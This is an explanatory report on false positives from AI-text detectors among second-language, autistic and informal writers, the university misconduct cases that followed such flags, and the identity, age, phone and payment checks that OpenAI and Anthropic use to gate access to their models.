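The first two rows are a better test of second-language writing than the Stanford comparison, because both groups were American pupils writing persuasive essays for the same kind of assessment, with about 4,000 essays in each. Desklib's gap of eight percentage points between the groups is far too large to be chance, while RADAR's is small. E5-small and ZipPy flagged around three-quarters or more of both groups, which makes them useless as detectors. The paper's figures for these two are also slightly inconsistent, so their small differences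 between learners and other pupils mean little.

Basu and colleagues also found racial differences unrelated to learning English. Desklib flagged 35% of essays by American Indian and Alaska Native pupils, compared with 14% of those by white pupils, though the first group included only 184 essays.

The rows on dialect and informal English are harder to interpret. The texts are tweets, phone messages and single sentences, which are too short for most detectors, and they come from different collections, so they differ in more than dialect. The lowest rates in the table are also misleading. ZipPy flagged almost no human tweets because it labelled nearly every short text human, including nearly all the AI-written ones. The "Gen Z" sentences give a cleaner comparison because each has a standard English version with the same meaning. Three of the four detectors flagged the informal versions much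 more often.

Autistic writers have made similar complaints about detectors, and Summer Chambers and Matthew Kelley tested these complaints in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. They ran 59,947 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums about autism and the rest from 12 general forums, through a free detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts on the autism forums tended to be shorter, and detectors make more mistakes on short texts, so they repeated the test with every post cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, and after the researchers adjusted for other features of the text, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the autism forums.

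The gap is statistically solid but amounts to five posts in a thousand, and it was measured on one outdated detector. The researchers could not confirm which posters were autistic, and some posts date from after ChatGPT's release, so a few flags may have been correct. Posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity than the others, so predictable prose doesn't explain the gap.

This study's overall false-positive rate, under 2%, is hard to reconcile with the 95% that Jabarian and Imas measured for RoBERTa, which appears to be the same detector or a close relative. Park and colleagues found 93% for a detector of the same family on researchers' manuscripts. Differences in the kind of text may explain some of the gap. Someone may also have misread the output. The detector labels each text "Real" or "Fake" and gives a probability, and mistaking the probability of "Real" for that of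 "Fake" would turn a false-positive rate of 5% into 95%.

Free detectors may wrongly flag fewer people than the 95% figure implies, but they can keep their false-positive rate low only by missing most AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno set the thresholds of four public detectors, including RADAR and Binoculars, so that each flagged 1% of human-written abstracts. All four then missed more than two-thirds of the abstracts that AI had rewritten, whichever model had rewritten them.

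### Tools and settings that still show a gap

Few tests report separate rates for second-language writers and a comparison group. The table lists those that do, for detectors available today.

| Detector and texts | Second-language writers | Comparison group | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, learners' texts | 0.03% | 0.01% (general rate) | Pangram |
| Turnitin, 300 words or more | 1.4% | 1.3% | Turnitin |
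| Plagramme, Czech essays | 2.0% | 1.0% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| Plagramme, TOEFL and American school essays | 23.1% | 0% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| RADAR, American school essays | 37% | 35% | Basu and colleagues |
| Desklib, American school essays | 23% | 15% | Basu and colleagues |

GPTZero belongs with Pangram and Turnitin, since Isley and colleagues found no gap for it, though they gave no separate rates. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, an article from a British higher-education think tank, argues that false-positive rates vary widely between tools and are worst for students who learned English later. The rates do vary widely. They are also worse for these students with Plagramme on English essays and with Desklib, but the independent evidence doesn't support the claim for GPTZero or Pangram on full-length essays. Universities use Turnitin widely, but no one outside the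 company seems to have published a test of the current version on learners' essays.

A detector's settings can affect its error rate more than the choice of detector does. Pangram and GPTZero both have a "mixed" label for texts they classify as part human and part AI. When Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" essays as flags, the share of pre-ChatGPT applicants whom Pangram wrongly flagged rose from under 1% to 6–12%, depending on the year. GPTZero's rate rose to 5–7% when they also accepted low-confidence labels. They did not report results under these looser settings separately for international applicants, so it is unknown whether the extra errors affect international and other applicants equally.

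Using several detectors at once adds errors. Nakajima and Mizuno built 23 detectors, each specialised in one AI model and set to flag 1% of human abstracts. When they counted a flag from any one detector as enough, they wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A teacher who runs an essay through several tools until one flags it is doing the same thing on a smaller scale.

A student's risk also grows with every essay. If a student hands in 40 essays of more than 300 words during a degree, and Turnitin's own error rates apply to each one independently, the chance of at least one wrong flag would be about 43% for a second-language writer and 41% for a first-language writer. In practice, errors probably cluster on people whose style resembles a machine's, so fewer students would be wrongly flagged, but some of them would be flagged several times.

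## What happens to a writer who is flagged?

A flag harms a writer only when someone acts on it. That person is usually the course instructor, who sees the score first and decides whether to ignore it, talk to the student or file a report.

### From a score to a penalty

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, New York judge Marber (2026) reconstructed one case almost day by day. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University on Long Island, submitted a history essay on 7 November 2024. Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated, and the professor gave it a zero. Newby denied using AI when he met the professor on 20 November, and the professor filed a report the same day. Newby sent the university's academic integrity officer results from two other detectors that put the chance of AI authorship at 0%.

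On 3 December the officer told Newby that the professor had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or be barred from registering for courses. The professor then told Newby by email that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and that the office's system seemed to hold students responsible by default unless they objected again. Newby appealed to the officer who had issued the finding, who rejected the appeal on 7 December, a month after Newby submitted the essay.

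Newby's penalty at Adelphi was fairly mild, but a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit*, which puts the cost of the family's legal challenge at six figures. They won in January 2026, when a judge of the Nassau County Supreme Court, a state trial court, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record.

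A New York court reviewing discipline at a private university considers only whether the university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. Judge Marber concluded that Adelphi had done both, because the professor's email undermined the accusation, the officer ignored the other detectors' results, Newby had no chance to consult an adviser, and the same person handled the finding and the appeal. The other detectors' results were weak evidence of innocence, since free detectors miss a lot of AI text, but Adelphi's rules required the officer to consider them. Marber did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy or on who wrote the essay. Plagiarism Today, relying on a newspaper report, writes that the judge found the allegations "completely false", but the judgment contains no such finding.

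### The ombudsman's cases

Students in England and Wales can contest a university's decision much more cheaply through the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for student complaints. It charges them nothing, and they don't need a lawyer. In July 2025 it published six anonymous case summaries about AI, and in four of them a detector had flagged the student's work.

The case most relevant to second-language writers in OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) began when Turnitin reported a high percentage of AI text in an international student's assignment. The university called the student to an oral examination on the work. A panel then found that the student had used AI material without acknowledging it and had colluded with another person. The student had to retake the module and write a reflective essay, and the university said it would lower the overall degree mark by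 10%.

The university claimed that the student had admitted in the viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript contained no such admission. The student had described using Google to find synonyms, because English was not their first language. The university's procedures called for asking students for notes, drafts and earlier versions, but the panel considered none of these. The university also did not consider whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native English speakers. The OIA partly upheld the complaint and recommended a fresh decision. It accepted the collusion finding, because an outside tutor had given more help than the university's proof-reading policy allowed.

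The OIA found that the university should have considered whether the detector was biased, but did not find that it was. There is too little independent evidence on Turnitin to settle the question. Even so, doubts about the score would have given the panel a reason to look at the student's drafts.

The OIA fully upheld a complaint from another international student, who received a zero after a Turnitin flag and a viva. The university had not shared its evidence beforehand. The viva, held some time after submission, tested the student's knowledge of the subject and gave them no opportunity to explain how they had worked on the assignment. The student had used Grammarly, believing the rules allowed this for someone whose first language was not English. The university rejected the appeal without meaningfully addressing that point.

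An autistic student received a zero, with any reassessment capped at a pass, even though the same software had flagged an earlier essay that the university later accepted as genuine. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, and the university then reconsidered and found no misconduct. In the remaining case, a postgraduate failed a module over a flagged essay that also contained fake references, a common sign of AI text. The student supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The OIA was concerned that the university hadn't explained why this evidence didn't persuade it, and the university agreed to look at the case again.

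Only the autistic student's final outcome is public, so these four cases are better evidence of unfair procedures than of wrong flags. They also can't show how common such cases are, since the OIA picked them for their lessons. OIA's *Trends in complaints* reports 4,234 complaints in 2025, of which about 210 (5%) concerned academic discipline of any kind. The OIA found 61% of these disciplinary complaints not justified, and complaints about AI did not grow rapidly. OIA's *Casework note* suggests that students may be less likely to complain when a university responds to a first offence with teaching or a light penalty.

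In the two other summaries, the OIA found against the student. One student admitted in a viva to using AI in a dissertation without declaring it, and the OIA accepted the mark of zero because the university had considered the student's notes and explanations and applied a clear policy. In the other, an MBA student had run a marker's feedback through a detector, which labelled it partly AI-generated. The university replied that detectors were not conclusive, and the OIA agreed that the marker's account of how they had worked deserved more weight than the detector's score, an argument that accused students can also make.

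### What the student has to prove

In principle, the burden of proof is on the university. According to the OIA, it must show that misconduct is more likely than not and give the student all the evidence, including any detector report. It should also consider whether assumptions about AI use could be biased against the writing style of someone whose first language is not English.

In practice, a detector gives no reasons that a student could rebut, so the student has to show how they wrote the text. William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis, cleared himself in 2023 with the edit history of a Google document, according to the *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) from GradPilot, a company that sells essay help. Students who draft on paper or in a program that keeps no history have less to show. Notes in a student's first language may even look like evidence of machine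 translation.

### Why it can be harder for a student from abroad

A student visa normally depends on enrolment, so a suspension that sets a local student back a year can end a foreign student's right to stay in the country. British universities sponsor their foreign students' visas, and the OIA urges them to resolve disputes about attendance and fees promptly, so that any errors are found before a visa is cut short. The same reasoning applies to a misconduct case that ends in expulsion. Foreign students may also have to defend themselves in a second language before a panel that can misunderstand them, as happened to the student who searched for synonyms.

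There is no good evidence on whether international students lose their cases more often. They bring 39% of all complaints to the OIA, while Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* puts their share of UK students at 24%. They don't seem reluctant to complain, then, though complaints about fees, refunds and visas explain at least part of the gap. They do worry slightly more about false accusations. In a comment under Aformeziem's article, Studiosity, a company that sells study support, cites its 2026 survey with YouGov, in which 75% of students who use AI were stressed about being falsely accused, compared with 81% of international students.

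The American lawsuit that raises these issues most directly is against Yale. In spring 2024 Thierry Rignol, a French executive MBA student, handed in a 30-page exam when most were closer to 20. A teaching assistant flagged it, partly because of its "near perfect punctuation and grammar", according to the complaint quoted in GovTech's *Yale Student Suing Over Accusation of Improper AI Use*. A professor then ran it through GPTZero, which rated AI use as likely in several answers. The professor also found that one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's.

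Yale repeatedly asked Rignol for the Word file behind his PDF. He had written the exam in Apple Pages, but this only became clear at a hearing in November, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026). The Honor Committee suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming", without deciding whether he had used AI. After he appealed, it met again, concluded that he had used AI, and gave him an F.

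Rignol sued in February 2025, alleging that Yale discriminated against him because of his national origin, tried to coerce a false confession and denied him due process. The Yale Daily News reports that, according to the suit, a Yale official suggested he could lose his F-1 student visa and be deported. He was not in the country on an F-1 visa, but a student who was would have had a strong reason to confess. Yale says he ignored its requests for the file.

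Rignol has lost the early rulings. The judge refused to let him sue anonymously and in May 2025 declined to lift his suspension because he had not shown that it would cause irreparable harm, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension* (2025). That November she paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the case (Steele, 2025, *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*). By August 2026 the suit had grown to 13 counts and was still far from trial.

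The court has not ruled on the discrimination claim. Rignol cites a "known bias" of GPTZero against non-native speakers, but the admissions study found no evidence of such a bias. The study could have missed a small gap, however. The claim that staff found good English suspicious in a foreigner doesn't depend on the software.

### Accusations without a detector

A University of Michigan undergraduate suing as Jane Doe alleges that her instructor mistook the effects of anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder for AI writing. Her clinicians had warned that a formal tone and meticulous structure could give that impression, according to The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues*. The complaint does not name a detector. It says the instructor relied on his impression of her style and on comparisons with AI output generated from her outlines.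 Such output would resemble her essays even if she had written them herself.

Hoodline's *U-M Chatbot Crackdown Backfires As Ann Arbor Student Sues To Save Diploma* (2026) reports that a University of Michigan student was given a "No Record" grade, disciplinary probation and a reflective essay to write, and that she wants the court to order an appeals process that takes account of her disability. GradPilot says the judge denied a preliminary injunction in May 2026 and had not yet ruled on the university's motion to dismiss.

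The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a Chinese doctoral student, over a preliminary exam. He called the expulsion "a death penalty" in an interview with MPR News (*‘A death penalty’*, 2025). According to Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a law firm's guide for universities, the professor became suspicious because Yang's writing style had changed and he had used ideas the course hadn't covered. GradPilot also lists GPTZero among the evidence. A federal court dismissed Yang's suit in October 2025 because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal. A state appeals court upheld the expulsion in February 2026.

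Newby won and Yang lost largely because of how their universities handled the accusations. By GradPilot's count, no US court has ruled against a detector itself. A university that follows its own rules carefully can therefore expect to win, even if the student is innocent.

### Writers who use AI only to fix their English

Many second-language writers do use AI, but only to improve the language of work that is otherwise their own. Karr and colleagues tested how often detectors flag such texts. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and the rest from 2023–2025. The rewrites ranged from polishing the prose, using only the abstract, to writing a new abstract from the full article. The researchers then ran every version through a "humanizer", software that disguises AI text to evade detectors.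 The table shows the share that Pangram and GPTZero flagged.

| Version of the abstract | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Polished by AI | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Written anew by AI from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions after disguise | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

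The older abstracts are the clearest evidence. Neither detector flagged any of their original versions, so the flags on the polished versions came from the AI's rewording of human writing. The flags on recent originals are ambiguous, since some authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent originals in theology and 2% in chemistry, which could reflect a difference in AI use or in style.

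A higher threshold would do little to protect people who only use AI to polish their writing. When Karr and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 on the recent abstracts, the share of polished versions flagged fell by only 0.3 percentage points for each detector.

The study did not test multilingual writers, translation or student essays. Its "light" edits were also fairly heavy, because the prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make at least some changes, without limiting it to grammar. A student who accepts a few corrected verb endings probably runs a smaller risk, but someone with weaker English has more to correct and is likely to accept more rewording. The researchers didn't check whether the disguised abstracts kept their meaning, so some might have lost marks for quality.

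A flag on polished text is a mistake if the university allows language help, because the student is then accused of something permitted. If the university forbids such help, the flag is correct, as it was for many international applicants in the admissions study.

Universities have good reasons to forbid students from polishing their essays with AI. Readers can't tell from a finished essay whether AI corrected the student's sentences or supplied the argument, so if polishing is allowed, everyone who is caught can claim to have done only that. Universities already limit help from people, as the collusion finding shows, and it would be odd to let software do what a tutor may not. In some courses, the degree also certifies that the student can write clearly. The tools also do much more than correct spelling. A reader commenting on Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over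 generative AI detection tool* (2025) complains that Grammarly inserts citations and changes the content of students' writing, while many British universities promote its free version as an ethical aid.

A ban on AI editing is hard to enforce because it mostly catches writers who don't hide their use of it. Karr and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which universities either forbid AI editing and deny multilingual writers legitimate support, or police it with tools that punish acceptable use and miss deliberate evasion.

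### Universities that dropped detectors, and those that kept them

Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and at the company's advertised error rate of 1%, about 750 of them could have been wrongly flagged as AI-written. This estimate assumes that people wrote all the papers, which is reasonable because nearly all of them predated ChatGPT. It is not a count of students who were accused.

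Washington State University cancelled its AI detector contract in February 2026. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes a university memo estimating that about 1,485 of the 148,547 assignments checked in one term were wrongly flagged. This is probably too high, because it applies a 1% error rate to every assignment, including the AI-written ones. But between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. Some of those students may have cheated, so the detector may have failed the university as well as the honest students.

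Yale's teaching centre does not endorse detection software, and the university has disabled Turnitin's AI feature. Cornell considers detection unlikely to be a workable solution, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to provide a detector. UCLA and UC San Diego dropped detection in 2024, according to Aformeziem, and Curtin University in Australia did so in January 2026. The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using Turnitin's detector in September 2025, citing unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations. *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) surveyed nine South African universities and found that some had discontinued detectors and one had never adopted them.

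Switching off the software doesn't always stop staff from using a detector. Rignol's complaint alleges that his professor used GPTZero even though Yale's policies prohibited such tools.

According to Aformeziem, UK universities have mostly kept detectors. One reason is money, since oral exams and staged submissions take more staff time per student than a take-home essay, and 43% of English universities forecast deficits. Cheating is also growing, and HEPI reports that the share of UK undergraduates who put AI text straight into their submissions rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) cites research published in November 2026 by England's university regulator and the charity Advance HE, which found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement.

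Michigan State University takes a middle position. Its guidance, which GradPilot quotes, treats detector results as "potential indicators" that should never be the sole basis for a finding. Turnitin gives the same warning about its own scores, and Steptoe advises universities to treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student. This approach is much fairer than Adelphi's procedure, but nearly all flags come from undisguised AI text, so many will fall on students who used AI to polish their English and few on those who paid for a humanizer.

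## Who fails an identity check?

Unlike a detector's verdict on a piece of writing, an identity check is based on a document and often a face. Honest people can fail because they lack the right document, because the software does not recognise them, or because their passport is from a country that is not accepted. OpenAI and Anthropic both run identity checks, but the consequences of failing are more serious at one company than at the other.

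### What the two companies ask for

OpenAI's April 2025 identity check limited advanced models to organisations with an ID from a country where the company offers its API, which lets other firms' software use its models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days and that some organisations would not qualify. Shortly before, OpenAI had announced that it would remove accounts from China and North Korea that it believed people were using for surveillance and influence operations.

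OpenAI has since changed its rules and now sometimes asks for company records, such as a tax number or registration documents, as well as or instead of a personal ID. Its help page no longer mentions 90 days. One person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying more than once may lead to blocked access. A freelancer who runs two small companies therefore can't verify both with the same passport.

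Claude's identity check began in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. A new privacy policy followed on 8 July. The State of AI reports that the policy covers personal accounts (Free, Pro and Max) but not business plans or the API. Anthropic's spokesperson referred reporters to a post by the company's Thariq Shihipar that described the check as part of an appeals process for a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned.

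According to Anthropic's help page, users may see a prompt to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks, and organisations may have to verify too. EconoTimes reports that accessing Claude from an unsupported region or reselling it without authorisation can also lead to a check. Someone who gets the prompt can't tell from it whether Anthropic suspects them of anything.

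| | OpenAI's organisation check | Claude's identity check |
|---|---|---|
| What passing gives | Some locked models, features or programmes, if other conditions are met | Continued use of the account, or of certain capabilities |
| Accepted documents | Unexpired physical photo ID from a supported country or territory | Unexpired physical photo ID from "most countries" |
| Selfie | If requested | If requested, taken with a phone |
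| Who holds the images | The help page does not name the holder | Persona |
| After a failed check | Existing access continues; a retry or appeal only if the notice offers one | Several attempts, then a help form |
| If the account is closed | Not part of this check | A separate appeal form |

A developer who fails OpenAI's identity check keeps their account and whatever access they had before, but failing can still hurt someone whose product depends on an advanced model. Some Claude users say they lost their accounts. OpenAI's separate eligibility checks on ordinary users may also have more serious consequences than its developer check.

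### People without a document, or with the wrong one

The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from about 850 million a few years earlier. Most live in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and roughly half are children. None of them could pass either check, but the figure greatly overstates how many people the checks shut out today, because children aren't allowed to use Claude anyway and many of the adults have no internet connection or can't afford a paid plan. The checks will matter more as more of these adults get online and can afford to pay.

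The people who fail today are probably more often those who have some papers, but not the kind the companies accept. Both companies refuse the temporary paper IDs that many places issue while a new card is in the post. They also require an unexpired document, and refugees often can't renew a passport because they would have to apply to the government they fled. A registration card from the UN refugee agency doesn't qualify, because a government has to issue the ID.

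OpenAI's list includes two documents that many migrants hold, residence permits and employment authorisation cards. Anthropic names passports, driving licences and national identity cards as common examples, so it may accept permits too. But the requirement for a physical card makes permits less useful, because some governments have stopped printing them. Britain, for instance, began replacing its plastic residence permits with an online record in 2024. A foreigner there may have to use a passport from home, which can cause trouble if that country is unsupported.

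OpenAI's rule depends on which country issued the ID. Russia is not a supported country for the API, so on a plain reading a Russian passport would fail wherever its holder lives, while a German residence permit held by the same person would pass. A developer asked about this in *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, and got no official answer. Another user replied that the provider is Persona and that its database has a category for Russian internal passports. That suggests the software can read the document, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI accepts it.

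People can also fail an identity check because they lack the required device. What appears to be an older version of Anthropic's help page listed a phone or a computer with a camera as options, but the newer version lists only a phone.

### When the software doesn't recognise the face

To compare a selfie with the portrait on an ID, software turns each face into a set of numbers and calculates how similar the two sets are. It accepts the faces as a match if the score is above a threshold. When two photos of the same face score too low, the software wrongly rejects an honest person, an error called a false non-match. A false match lets an impostor through. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, and text detectors have a similar tradeoff.

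The best-known evidence on how these errors differ between groups comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software. In a study published in December 2019, it ran 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photos of about 8.5 million people. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were between ten and more than a hundred times as frequent in some groups as in others. They were more common among women than men. They were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans, though several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces.

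Most claims that face recognition is racially biased rely on false-match rates, but in an identity check these rates mainly measure how often impostors pass. A high false-match rate for Nigerian women means that a thief with a stolen Nigerian passport has a better chance of passing. It doesn't cause the check to reject the passport's owner.

False non-matches varied much less between groups than false matches did, often by a factor below three, and the pattern depended on the algorithm and the photos. With good application photos, they were rare in every group. With poorer photos taken at border crossings, they were more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. A selfie taken in a dim room on a cheap phone is more like a border photo than an application photo. Algorithms have improved a great deal since 2019, and the best now reject well under 1% of genuine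 pairs in NIST's tests. Rates may still differ between groups by a factor of two or three, but they are small in these tests, and nobody outside the companies knows the rates for real applicants.

False matches could still harm honest people when a company lets each person verify only once, as OpenAI does. If the company enforced that rule by comparing each new face with all the faces it had already verified, a false match would make a new applicant look like someone trying a second time. This would happen most often to people in groups with high false match rates. OpenAI doesn't explain how it enforces its limit, and it may only compare document numbers.

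Retrying helps with some failures and not others. If one genuine selfie in 50 failed by chance, only one person in 125,000 would fail three times running. Failures caused by blurred photos are roughly like this, so Anthropic's advice to retake the photo in better light makes sense. Retrying doesn't help when the ID photo is eight years old, or when illness or gender transition has changed the person's face since it was taken. In a thread titled *"Organization could not be verified"* on OpenAI's forum, one developer reports that the check locked after two attempts with a valid ID whose photo was "slightly old". Another got through after OpenAI reset the check, and also describes a workaround of inviting a second account into the organisation and verifying with that.

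Someone working alone may have no colleague to invite. *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)* describes a first attempt with a previously unused ID and matching profile details. Every step seemed to succeed, but OpenAI then rejected the identity and offered no retry. Another user guessed that the region might be the problem. These accounts come from people who failed and posted on a help forum, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

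### Adults who are taken for minors

Claude's terms require users to be at least 18. In the past, most people did not have to prove their age, but age-verification laws have begun to make technology companies check, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic may now ask certain users to prove their age as well as their identity. The older version of its help page listed use by under-18s among the reasons for closing an account after verification. The newer version mentions only a "variety of reasons", with repeated rule-breaking as the example.

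Software can estimate age from a face, though not precisely. When NIST tested six such programs in 2024, the most accurate was off by about three years on average on visa photos, and errors were almost always larger for women's faces. If a program's guesses were right on average and its errors followed a bell curve with that average size, it would judge about 30% of 20-year-olds to be under 18, about 4% of 25-year-olds and almost no 30-year-olds. The real rates probably differ, since accuracy varies with age, but the burden clearly falls on young adults. Most of them can correct the mistake with a passport and lose only a few minutes and some privacy, but a 20-year-old without an accepted document can't.

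A company can also guess age from how someone uses the service. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude account bans by a Chinese technology outlet, describes a user in mainland China whose account Anthropic closed after more than a year because its system judged the user to be under 18. The user had half expected to lose the account for being in China, which Claude does not serve, and found the stated reason absurd. It is unclear from the story whether the system relied on a face, the conversations or something else. If the judgment was wrong, it made little difference here, because Anthropic could properly have closed the account over location, but the same mistake would have wrongly excluded a 19-year-old in Canada.

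### Accounts closed after a Russian or Chinese passport

The most serious complaints appeared in October 2026, when users on Reddit, X and Telegram wrote that Anthropic had closed their Claude accounts immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Anthropic officially offers Claude. He had a four-year visa but not permanent residence or citizenship. He used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, for work, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before closing his account. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) quotes his post: "No explanation, no warning, just suspended."

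Russians in Georgia and Armenia described similar closures. One in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security staff apparently wrote that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that a team had confirmed them, without identifying the violation. According to Tech Times UK, nobody has independently verified that the letter is authentic. Another user reported losing an appeal and being able to use the account only to export old chats.

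All of this comes from the people affected. Anthropic's written rules don't mention citizenship, so if the company did close the New Zealand account because of the passport alone, it went beyond its own rules.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic treats a passport as evidence of where someone lives when it has no other proof. This would fit Meduza's observation that the closures also affected Russians who live abroad without a residence permit. The inference would be a poor one, because millions of people live outside the country that issued their passport, and it would hurt recent arrivals most. Anthropic accepts driving licences, and a New Zealand one might have avoided the problem, but applicants have no warning that their choice of document could matter.

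The check may also have come at the end of an investigation. If Shihipar's description is accurate, the people asked for ID were already under suspicion, perhaps because they had used Claude through a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) or opened it while visiting family in Russia. Meduza reports a wave of blocks in early October against people in unsupported regions who used VPNs. Some of these users may have broken the rules unknowingly or without mentioning it. Closing accounts within moments of an upload suggests an automatic response to the document, but a company that already had its evidence might also act as soon as the ID arrived.

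The reports from Chinese passport holders make a blanket rule by nationality less likely, at least for China. Some passed and kept using Claude, while others lost access after passing. EconoTimes describes one subscriber whose passport the reviewers accepted before Anthropic revoked access, and another who passed on 31 October, faced a second check on 12 November and then lost the account. Several users reported that they could not change the document type when Anthropic asked for a second ID, or that the support pages led back to where they started. These differing outcomes could come from a system that weighs several signals or from inconsistent reviewers.

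People who pass seldom write about it, so the complaints can't be used to estimate how often Russians or Chinese fail. Settling the question would require comparing the closure rate for Russian passport holders in supported countries with the rate for other users Anthropic had flagged for the same reasons. Only Anthropic has the figures, and by 12 November it had released no totals for checks or closures.

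The company had not commented on the Russian complaints when Meduza and Tech Times UK published their articles at the end of October. It then updated its policy, effective 12 November, with a section headed as a clarification of the rules on supported regions. Meduza found that the country list was identical to the one from May. The company did not explain in the update how the rules apply to someone living in New Zealand with a Russian passport, and EconoTimes' article the day after the update took effect included no answer from the company.

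Users' accounts suggest that the result of an appeal is hard to predict. TMTPost collected stories from Chinese forums, most of them from before the identity check. Some people waited months for a reply, while one recovered an account with the single line "I use it for coding." A paying subscriber lost an account in January 2025, opened another and lost that within a minute. Anthropic then restored the first account and apologised. Users also share a template letter in which the writer poses as an American who had to use Claude on a business trip to China. Many of these people really were in an unsupported region, so not every successful appeal deserved to succeed. Template letters also make it harder for a reviewer to believe an honest traveller with a similar story.

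### The cost of passing

AI companies check identities to keep banned users out, but they also have legal reasons. OpenAI has used Persona to screen new users against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, Biometric Update reports, and a company that serves someone on such a list can face penalties. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) also mentions pressure on AI companies to reduce fraud and underage use. Screening can wrongly flag an honest person who shares a name with someone on a list. OpenAI said it could follow up with further verification or a manual review, where that person would have to prove they are not the one listed.

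Everyone who passes gives up some privacy. Anthropic's July policy added facial geometry templates to the data it may collect, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. These templates are numerical descriptions of a face that matching software compares. If they leak, people can't change their faces as they could a password. The templates may count as biometric information under some US states' privacy laws.

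Anthropic limits what its partners may do with the data, but it can disclose the data in response to valid legal process. The older version of its help page allowed Persona to use the data to improve fraud prevention and promised deletion within set retention limits. The newer version refers to "fraud prevention partners" in the plural, restricts them to verification and fraud prevention, and leaves retention to Anthropic's general privacy policy. *Official* (2026), a post on a privacy forum, links the messaging service Discord's decision to drop Persona to a user backlash and a reported data exposure in February 2026. This is second-hand evidence about one incident, but incidents of this kind make people worry about giving documents to an outside firm.

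A verified account ties a legal name and a face to a record of questions. This is riskier for people such as Russian exiles or Chinese dissidents, whose questions may include things their government would like to know. Employees with access through a company plan seem to avoid most of this risk, if the exemption for business plans still holds. People who pay for their own subscription, including students, freelancers and the unemployed, don't have that protection.

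## Who is kept out by payment and phone checks?

Most customers never face an identity check, but anyone who wants a paid AI plan needs a payment method the company accepts, and often a mobile number. These requirements are hardest to meet in poor countries, where few people have bank cards and many use mobile money, an account held with a phone company instead of a bank.

### What a card or a phone number does for the company

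Email addresses are free, so a company that asks for nothing else can't stop one person from opening thousands of accounts. Phone numbers cost money, and Anthropic allows three Claude accounts per number, so someone who wants 3,000 accounts needs 1,000 numbers. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents each, the numbers would cost $500, or about 17 cents per account. A spammer who earns 10 cents from each account before Anthropic closes it would lose money, but one who earns a dollar would still profit.

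A phone number or card also connects accounts to each other, so a company that bans one account can look for others that share the same card. The link to a real person is less direct, because the AI company relies on identity checks by banks and by SIM sellers, which most countries require to ask for ID. A phone number starts with a country code, and the first digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it. Both help a company enforce its list of supported regions, although they show where someone got the SIM or card, not where that person is now.

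Anthropic and OpenAI give misuse as the reason for phone checks. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* cites "spam and abuse". OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* excludes landlines, premium numbers and internet-based numbers such as Google Voice because they are often associated with fraud or abuse. Google has also used phone checks to keep out spammers, but in 2024 it let people receive the code by voice call on a home phone, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic allows.

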